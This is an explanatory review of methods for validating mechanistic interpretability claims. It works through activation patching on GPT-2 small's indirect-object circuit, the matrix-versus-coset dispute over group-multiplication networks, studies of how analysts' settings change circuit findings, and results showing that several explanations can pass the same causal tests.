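# Community-reviewed guidelines for validating mechanistic interpretability claims

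## What does a mechanistic interpretability claim assert, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network but don't write the computations it learns, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. They record the numbers inside the network, alter some of them, and publish claims about what the parts do. Much of this work aims at safety, because people would like to monitor and correct AI systems by looking inside them as well as watching how they behave.

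Mechanistic interpretability has many tests for its claims but no agreed rule on which tests a claim must pass before anyone relies on it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers write these guidelines publicly, debate them with evidence and keep revising them. Whether that would help depends partly on what researchers are claiming, because very similar wording can cover claims of very different strength.

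### A running example

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most people would. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model does it from start to finish in *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same model and the same kind of sentence, partly because the model gets some of these sentences wrong.

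GPT-2 small turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates those lists through twelve layers. The intermediate values are called activations. At the end, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next word. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. The model has 144 of them, and one might carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept or property, such as "this name has occurred before". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing the sentence with "Mary".

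Researchers use several tools to find these things. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read a property from the model's activations, such as which of the two names occurs twice. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It might find a repeated-name feature even if nobody was looking for one. Steering alters the model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour, for example to make it answer "John". Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its values with zero, an average or values from another input.

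### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that some information is present in the network. If a probe can nearly always identify the repeated name from the activations on the last word, the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers between 2016 and 2019 compiled a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, but the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from such a catalogue.

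To test a claim that a component affects the output, the researcher has to intervene, for example by changing what a head produces and checking whether the score for "Mary" changes. A correlation between the head's activity and the answer isn't enough, because something earlier in the network could be driving both. Even a clean effect doesn't show what the component contributes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a steering direction that reliably shifts behaviour gives the researcher a way to control that behaviour, but may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

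A claim that a set of components carries out a behaviour also requires evidence about the rest of the network. Researchers need to show that the set can produce the behaviour with everything else disabled, that no components outside the set do the same job, and that the set contains no unnecessary components. Showing that individual attention heads each have some effect doesn't establish any of these.

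The most demanding claim is that the components follow a particular algorithm. Wang and colleagues proposed that, for the Mary and John sentences, the components find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The same heads could in principle run a different procedure, so the evidence has to show what each part does. The heads they call Name Movers should copy names, so Wang and colleagues fed names through each head's weights and measured how often the same name came out among the top five predictions. The rate was above 95% for all three Name Movers and below 20% for an average head.

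Wang and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This is good evidence that repetition matters but weaker evidence for the whole algorithm, and they admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. For lack of time, they also skipped some checks on the heads that detect duplicates. They left the MLP layers, the network's other main kind, largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer except the first is disabled.

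Joshi and colleagues sort claims in a related way, using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened on the same input if something had been different). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. In a pilot study they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, and roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The annotation relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which specialists may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a young field's terminology and don't take it as a sign of unreliable findings, so the figure shouldn't be read as an error rate.

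### Activation patching with numbers

Activation patching is the usual way to test whether a component affects the output. It copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. The model runs on a clean prompt, here the sentence above, and the researcher saves its activations.
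2. The model runs on a corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. The model runs on the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run.

The measure is the logit difference, which here is always the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Say it comes to 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching. (These figures are invented; over 100,000 real examples Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 on clean prompts.) The gap between clean and corrupted is 4.0, and patching has closed 3.0 of it:

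(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes in applying such a measure to a different type of network. For example, a patched difference of 4.0 would give 5/4, and one of −2.0 would give −1/4.

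The 3/4 means that, for this pair of prompts, putting one head's clean output into the corrupted run moves the model three quarters of the way back to its original preference for "Mary". This is a large causal effect for a single head.

A head that restores 3/4 of the clean behavior when patched may only be relaying an answer that other heads worked out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patched component has already received clean input from every earlier layer. Two heads in a chain could each restore 3/4, so the fraction does not measure a head's share of the computation.

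The score difference also doesn't show which name's score changed. If the corrupted run gives "Mary" 10 and "John" 11, a patch that raises "Mary" to 13 yields a difference of 2.0, and so does a patch that leaves "Mary" alone and lowers "John" to 8. Worse, a patch that merely broke the model and gave the two names equal scores would yield a difference of 0, which would count as a quarter restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores as well.

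Finally, patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts require a name as the next word, so heads that detect this requirement behave alike in both runs, and the experiment misses them. The result is also not evidence about prompts outside the range the researcher tested.

### Necessity, sufficiency, minimality and faithfulness

The experiment above copies clean values into a corrupted run to test sufficiency, meaning whether restoring this component brings the behaviour back. Copying corrupted values into a clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour fails without the component. A component can pass one test and fail the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If the behaviour requires two heads together (an AND gate), restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but breaking either one stops it. If either head is enough on its own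 (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one changes nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss real parts of the circuit in one of these cases.

GPT-2 small has something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. A simple removal test therefore greatly understates the role of the Name Movers, which do most of the copying in a normal run.

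Researchers disagree somewhat over how much the two directions of patching prove. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, lists one direction as measuring necessity and the other as measuring sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity, which they treat as a claim about what would have happened on one particular input. Establishing it requires an explicit account of what stays fixed when the component is removed, though they still regard patching in both directions as a practical step towards it.

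Faithfulness and minimality apply to whole explanations. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation, as measured by a stated test. Minimality means the circuit has no surplus parts. Wang and colleagues added completeness, which means the circuit includes everything the model uses.

Their circuit had 26 heads. To test its faithfulness, they replaced everything outside it with average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, did comparably well. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if a circuit leaves out half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones, the logit difference may look fully recovered. A high faithfulness score of this kind shows only that the circuit's output resembles the model's,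 although the word "faithfulness" suggests more.

The circuit did less well on the completeness test, in which Wang and colleagues disabled the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets where the circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit lacks something the model can use. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head made a difference of at least 1% under some condition.

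### Why checking a description remains unsolved

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. They think validation is weak and complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

One reason is that plausible descriptions are easy to produce. People who are shown the texts that activate a direction in a network most strongly will often find a theme in them, even when the direction is arbitrary. In one case cited by Sharkey and colleagues, annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

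Researchers could settle such cases by comparing the claim with the network's true computation, but that computation is unknown when the network learned it in training. They can instead write a small program, compile it into a network's weights and check whether an interpretability method recovers it. A method that passes this test may still fail on a large language model.

A claim may also divide the model into the wrong parts. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a simple description of one is probably incomplete. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units, but these lose information. Inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A circuit can also match the model on average across a dataset but match it poorly on individual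 sentences.

In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. Researchers can try to predict activations on new text, the effect of an ablation, or the inputs that make the model fail. They can also check whether the explanation helps with a practical task more than rival methods do, though the review found fair comparisons of this kind uncommon. These tests take time and labour, which is part of why studies have omitted them. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the field's standards as evolving.

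### Guidelines, standards and other checks

A guideline is a stated, revisable practice that a study should either follow or explain not following. For example, Lan and colleagues' guidelines include a version of "follow a successful probe with a causal intervention." A guideline becomes a standard when a venue, funder, company or regulator requires it. The wording may stay the same, but ignoring it now has consequences. An audit checks one study's claims and evidence against stated guidelines.

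A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or networks, such as networks that implement known programs, on which researchers score competing methods. A method could score highest on such a set and still give a wrong account of how GPT-2 small produces "Mary".

In peer review, a few experts judge a paper before publication, usually without rerunning the experiments. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the indirect-object paper, passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract on the conference's site reports 28 heads in the circuit, while the preprint reports 26. The discrepancy is small, but the paper's acceptance doesn't explain it.

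Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result recurs. Zhang and Nanda did part of this when they patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time on the same task. Every head they detected as important belonged to the published circuit, but they missed most of the Name Movers. Their experiment supports the claim that those heads affect the output, but it provides little evidence for or against the three-step algorithm. If the original study read too much into a patching score, an exact repeat will reproduce the score without correcting the misinterpretation.

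## How could two peer-reviewed papers disagree about the same network?

Lan and colleagues begin their case for guidelines with a dispute in which one team repeated another's study and reached a different explanation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reported that small networks solve a problem in algebra by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the set-up for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded that the networks sort their inputs into sets. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the first paper in 2023 and the second in 2024.

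### The task

Four cards start in the order A B C D. The shuffle y swaps the first and third cards, giving C B A D. The shuffle x then reverses the row, giving D A B C. A single shuffle, written xy, would turn A B C D directly into D A B C. The network receives x and y as input and must output xy.

Shuffles of this kind form a group, meaning that any two combine into another shuffle and each has an inverse that undoes it. Both teams worked mainly with five cards, which allow 120 shuffles and so 14,400 pairs. They trained each network on 40% of the pairs, and by the end of training it was almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

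The main networks had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron received one number that depended on x and another that depended on y, added them, and output the sum if it was positive and zero otherwise (a cut-off called a ReLU). The outputs fed into 120 scores, one for each possible answer. The two teams disagreed about what the numbers each neuron received meant and how the neurons combined them.

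### The matrix explanation

A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. One representation is a single number, +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Another is a grid of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. Chughtai and colleagues proposed three steps:

1. The network looks up the matrices for x and y.
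2. Its neurons multiply them, which gives the matrix for xy.
3. For each candidate answer z, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z and adds up the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is highest when z is the right answer.

The trace of the grid of zeros and ones is the number of cards that z puts in the right place. In the example, the trace is 4 for D A B C and 2 for D A C B. The networks tend to use a slightly smaller matrix, the standard representation, whose trace is always one lower.

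Chughtai and colleagues found that, in one five-card network, the traces from the +1/−1 and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The other four representations they considered contributed nothing. The same two representations explained almost all the variance in the input weights. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for xy, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched x alone or y alone made no difference. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven different groups.

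Step 2 had the least support. The team gave an explicit calculation for the single-number representation, but for larger matrices they mostly inferred the multiplication from finding its result in the neurons. That result accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that handled the standard representation.

### The coset explanation

Stander and colleagues noticed that the raw numbers going into each neuron took only a few distinct values. They explain this by proposing that each neuron tests something like whether card A ends up in place 4. The answer depends only on where y puts card A and which place x draws on to fill place 4. If these are the same place, A ends up fourth.

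Suppose the four places are assigned the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. These values are invented, but the paper has a similar example with five cards. The neuron subtracts the value of the place where y put A from the value of the place that x draws on. In the example, y puts A third and x fills place 4 from place 1, so the result is 3 − (−1) = 4. The neuron fires, which lowers the scores of answers with A in fourth place relative to other answers.

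The neuron that tests for place 2 gets −1 − (−1) = 0, and zero is the correct output because A does end up second. The neuron for place 1 gets −3 − (−1) = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. It therefore outputs zero even though A isn't first, and other neurons have to rule out the wrong placements it missed. Once they have ruled out enough of them, the right answer has the highest score.

The shuffles that leave a particular card in place form a subgroup, since combining any two of them still leaves it in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same additional shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that put A fourth. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups, which are harder to picture.

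The evidence came from 128 five-card networks and 100 six-card networks. For each neuron, the team searched every subgroup (156 of them for five cards) for the one whose cosets best sorted the neuron's values. Over 99.2% of neurons met the team's criterion for concentrating on cosets, and most of these had almost identical values within a coset. Removing the neurons that failed left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

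### Why the experiments didn't settle it

Stander and colleagues agreed that the scores follow the traces, but explained this differently. Two orders share a coset of the "A is fourth" kind whenever they put the same card in the same place, so counting shared cosets gives the same number as the trace of the grid. The first team's ablation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Any network that answers correctly must carry information about xy in its last layer, and removing that information should hurt its performance however the network computed it.

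Stander and colleagues looked for matrix lookup and multiplication, and reported none beyond the +1/−1 representation. They also ran interventions designed to test the coset explanation. One replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, so that neurons no longer zeroed out negative sums. This reduced the loss, which they considered a result the matrix explanation didn't predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial ones, so its networks cannot be using cosets in the way Stander and colleagues described. Each figure is the average accuracy over 128 networks:

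| Intervention | Five cards (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

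The effects go in the same direction in both columns, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss in both. The interventions' success was weak evidence for the coset explanation, though their failure could have counted against it.

### How the two explanations fit together

Wu and colleagues used the same task and architecture and found structure that both teams had missed. The standard representation's matrices rearrange a fixed set of five evenly spaced vectors, much as the shuffles rearrange five cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b′ for where a card starts and b for where it might end up. Up to scaling, the neuron adds this to the score of answer z:

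−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and a is a vector that gives each place its number. As in the card example, the bracket is the number of the place x draws on minus the number of the place where y put the card. The factor in front is a penalty, which is largest for answers that put the card in the place being tested.

Both earlier observations follow from this formula. The bracket depends on the entries of the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and it takes the same value for all shuffles in a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both properties, and that neither property alone is enough.

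The formula also explains why networks in the first paper learn the standard representation far more often than the other representation that uses 4×4 matrices. The standard representation's smallest set of vectors has five members, so a full circuit requires 5² = 25 neurons, while the other's has ten members and requires 10² = 100.

### What the compact proofs established

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to prove how accurate the networks are. Running all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the networks. A correct explanation should allow a shorter calculation, which they call a compact proof.

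Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. In this network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so a single run gives the margin between the right answer and the next-highest-scoring candidate. The program then calculates, for each pair of inputs, an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If that limit is smaller than the margin, the real network must also answer correctly. The guaranteed accuracy therefore never exceeds the true accuracy, although a false explanation can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

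They ran this on 100 five-card networks whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95% for 45 of them. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

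45 of the 100 networks didn't fit the new explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one numbering of the places, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks, which they discovered because the proofs failed. All 100 had both properties that the earlier papers described, so tests for those properties alone would have missed the difference.

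The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they accept that their assumptions may have been overly pessimistic. For instance, the coset explanation doesn't specify which numbers the places should have, and a bad choice would leave neurons inactive when they should fire. A guarantee of zero may therefore result from an incomplete explanation or a poor translation, so it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

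### Were they "partially correct, yet incomparable"?

"Partially correct" is fair. Chughtai and colleagues were right about which matrices matter but didn't explain how the neurons combine them. Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets but claimed to have "completely" reverse engineered the networks, even though they left the numbering of the places and part of the output weights unexplained.

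The two papers are mostly comparable, although Lan and colleagues blame methodological inconsistencies for the disagreement. Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the first team's set-up and spent a section comparing the two explanations point by point. Wu and colleagues then worked out the exact mathematical relation between the explanations. The comparison was laborious because the teams analysed the weights differently, one by representation and the other by coset, and each method tended to find the structure it was built to detect.

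### What the case shows about guidelines

The most useful missing test was a control that ran the same interventions on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism. Stander and colleagues could have used addition modulo 113, which the first paper had already studied and where the coset mechanism is impossible because 113 is prime. The control would have shown in 2023 that the interventions couldn't distinguish cosets from another algorithm, though it wouldn't have revealed the right one. For the first paper, a reporting rule might have helped more. Chughtai and colleagues did set out their evidence step by step, but a rule could also have required them to state which steps they had traced through the weights and which they had inferred from finding the expected result. That might have drawn readers' attention to the multiplication step.

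Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines probably wouldn't have caught either problem. Under them, researchers should run causal tests such as ablations, which both papers included, and compare their results with null baselines such as random models or scrambled labels. But a network with random weights gets only about one answer in 120 right, so swapping its inputs could hardly lower its accuracy. The coset interventions would have passed that comparison easily. The guidelines would need to specify that the control must be a network that does its task well by some other method.

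The opposite reading is that the system worked. The reconciliation came twenty months after the first paper, and nobody needed a guideline or a reviewing platform. The second team published its disagreement openly, and in the acknowledgements it thanked Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. New mathematics resolved the dispute, and no checklist would have supplied it. I think this reading is largely right about the case, so the dispute is a poor example of a field unable to sort out its own errors.

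This case is less reassuring about the rest of the field, where more than one explanation can also fit the same network. These researchers could test every possible input, had a complete mathematical theory of the task, and could train another hundred networks whenever they wanted. Stander and colleagues still found the work hard and warned that real models would be harder. Few claims about a large language model will be studied by three teams in succession, so running a control before publishing is much more practical than waiting for two other teams to check the claim.

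## How much do findings depend on the analyst's choices?

The teams in the algebra dispute analysed their networks in openly different ways. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a less obvious source of disagreement, the settings that analysts choose when they share the same model, task and software. On the one model and task tested, different defensible settings usually led to different conclusions.

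The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and lists no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. However, Mahale registered the analysis plan and success thresholds before running the main experiment, and kept a dated record of any changes.

### What flips

Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. An analyst who runs an automated circuit search has to make several choices, and Mahale varied seven of them, taking every option from a published implementation. One of the seven search algorithms crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit, because no circuit met the size threshold in the rest.

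A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings produce different statements. It was 0.7316, so about 73 in 100 pairs disagreed. Nine equally common statements would have given a rate of 0.8889. The statements summarize only the circuit's location and size. The model's own answers don't change with the settings, and Mahale didn't compare the algorithms a researcher might attribute to the circuits.

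The disagreement still matters. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in a small circuit in the late layers. The loosest cut-off Mahale proposes for filing a claim would require 80% of combinations to agree.

### Why fixing the metric isn't enough

Mahale also calculated how often analysts would disagree if they all made one of the choices in the same way:

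| Choice that analysts agree on | Options | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric that scores a circuit | 4 | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Search algorithm | 6 | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

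The metric matters most, but fixing it reduces disagreement by only 0.1377 because the other six choices still vary and can act in combination. Suppose a claim is "early" when two settings match and "late" when they differ. Random pairs of analysts will disagree half the time, even if everyone agrees on one of the settings. The seven reductions in the table add up to only about 0.25, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from combinations like this.

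One metric also dominates the 0.5939 average. Over half of the surviving circuits came from comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output degrades without the circuit. The size threshold discarded almost none of these circuits but most of the others. By Mahale's counts, comprehensiveness was the shared metric in about 77% of the same-metric pairs, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if everyone adopted the logit difference.

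Circuit size accounts for more of the disagreement than any of the seven choices. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and among circuits of equal size the flip rate fell to 0.2746. That average also combines very different cases, since 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each size up to 2,000 connections, while the circuits with 5,000 or more all produced the same statement.

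Some of these circuits are hard to defend. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest got only about half of the examples right. Every setting came from published work, but that doesn't make every combination sensible, and most analysts would discard a circuit that can't do the task. The 0.73 therefore probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. It's also unclear whether the result would hold for other models. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not yet done so.

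### Noise, method and ambiguity

A flip rate like Mahale's can mix three problems. Noise is variation from the prompts or random seed the analyst happened to draw. Sensitivity to method is variation from deliberate choices, such as whether to ablate with zeros or averages. Ambiguity, which researchers call non-identifiability, arises when several explanations pass every available test equally well.

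A guideline can require larger samples and repeated runs, which reduce noise. These don't make findings less sensitive to the choice of method, because each method may converge on a different answer, but a guideline can reveal that sensitivity by requiring researchers to report results under several methods. When several explanations fit the results equally well, a guideline can only require researchers to disclose this.

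Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025; published at ICML 2026) measured noise and sensitivity to method separately in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. To measure noise, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the whole circuit search on each. To measure sensitivity to method, they kept the prompts fixed and changed the search algorithm, the type of ablation or the way of averaging scores. They did this for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

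Both kinds of change produced very different circuits. Part of the reason is that a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. It varied widely even when Méloux and colleagues calculated it exactly, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Most researchers use faster approximations, which add error. They then keep only the connections that score highly enough, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

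Fixing the random seed removed only 0.0009 in Mahale's result, but this doesn't establish that noise hardly matters. The other choices were still varying, so the figure doesn't show how often a new sample of prompts alone would change the claim. The statements were also coarse, so some changes to a circuit would not affect them. For example, a circuit can exchange many connections without moving from the early layers to the late ones.

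### Faithfulness scores and ablation

Researchers knew before Mahale's study that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how they measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that researchers make in an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices in the same way.

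Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues ablated whole components outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. The difference matters because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, which makes the second test closer to what they claimed. Other reasonable variations of the test gave scores below 0%.

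Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. (These numbers are invented, but Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for the real circuit.)

Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a network whose program they knew, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys this information, so the connection seems essential, but replacing it with the value from another input preserves the information and makes the connection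 seem irrelevant.

Both results are correct, and they imply two different "true" circuits. An earlier study had tested three search algorithms with one type of ablation but scored them against the circuit implied by the other, so they appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type for the test and the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. A guideline could require researchers to state which question they are using ablation to answer, though it could not name the right type for every study.

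*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later found that a circuit's score also depends on which connections are kept during testing. A strict test keeps only the connections selected for the circuit. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection from any component where a selected connection starts, including many that the search had rejected. The looser test raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

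Makou and colleagues also found that different circuits don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task in which the model should produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, but each kind worked on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

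A test that never detects a difference would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use two separate mechanisms. The tests did detect a difference in those networks, but they could still have missed very small effects or specialisation inside individual components.

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the circuits in GPT-2 small. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, roughly what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale changed the method. Many circuits in Mahale's sample also barely do the task, so their mistakes would be close to random anyway. This can't fully explain the low agreement, because the mistakes were almost unrelated at every circuit size.

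*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes searching under many settings and reporting how often each connection appears. This sorts connections into a stable core, a group that depends on the settings, and probable noise. The tests covered only models with one or two billion parameters and short factual prompts. Recurrence is also limited as evidence, because how often a connection appears depends on which settings the analyst includes.

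### Explanations that pass the same tests

The clearest evidence of ambiguity comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through these circuits layer by layer and listed every logic gate (such as AND or OR) that each neuron's values could represent. This gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

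In the second approach, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They used two algorithms for XOR, which have different intermediate steps. One computes "either input but not both", and the other computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with values from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

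The number of interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

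These totals exaggerate how many different explanations there are. A few options at each neuron multiply into thousands of combinations, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs before noise is added, so the tests have few distinct cases for telling explanations apart. Still, two algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly, so passing it doesn't identify the algorithm. Nobody knows whether the problem is as bad in large language models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits.

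How ambiguous a finding is also depends on which tests are available. Cosets and matrices both seemed to explain the algebra networks until Wu and colleagues developed a more precise account and tested it with proofs. Researchers should say which tests failed to separate the explanations, because a better test may be found later.

### When causal abstraction becomes too easy

The test of copying neurons' values comes from causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a network to a simpler causal model. The two match if changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. In a large network, one variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a function that translates the activations into the simple model's variables and back. They usually restrict this map to linear functions, such as rotations.

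Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test can become meaningless. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map performs.

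Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models to a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, which picks the answer based on the order of the names. Complex maps between model and algorithm scored 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Comparing with a random network would catch this failure. Testing on new names would also help, because the maps did badly on names that weren't in their training data.

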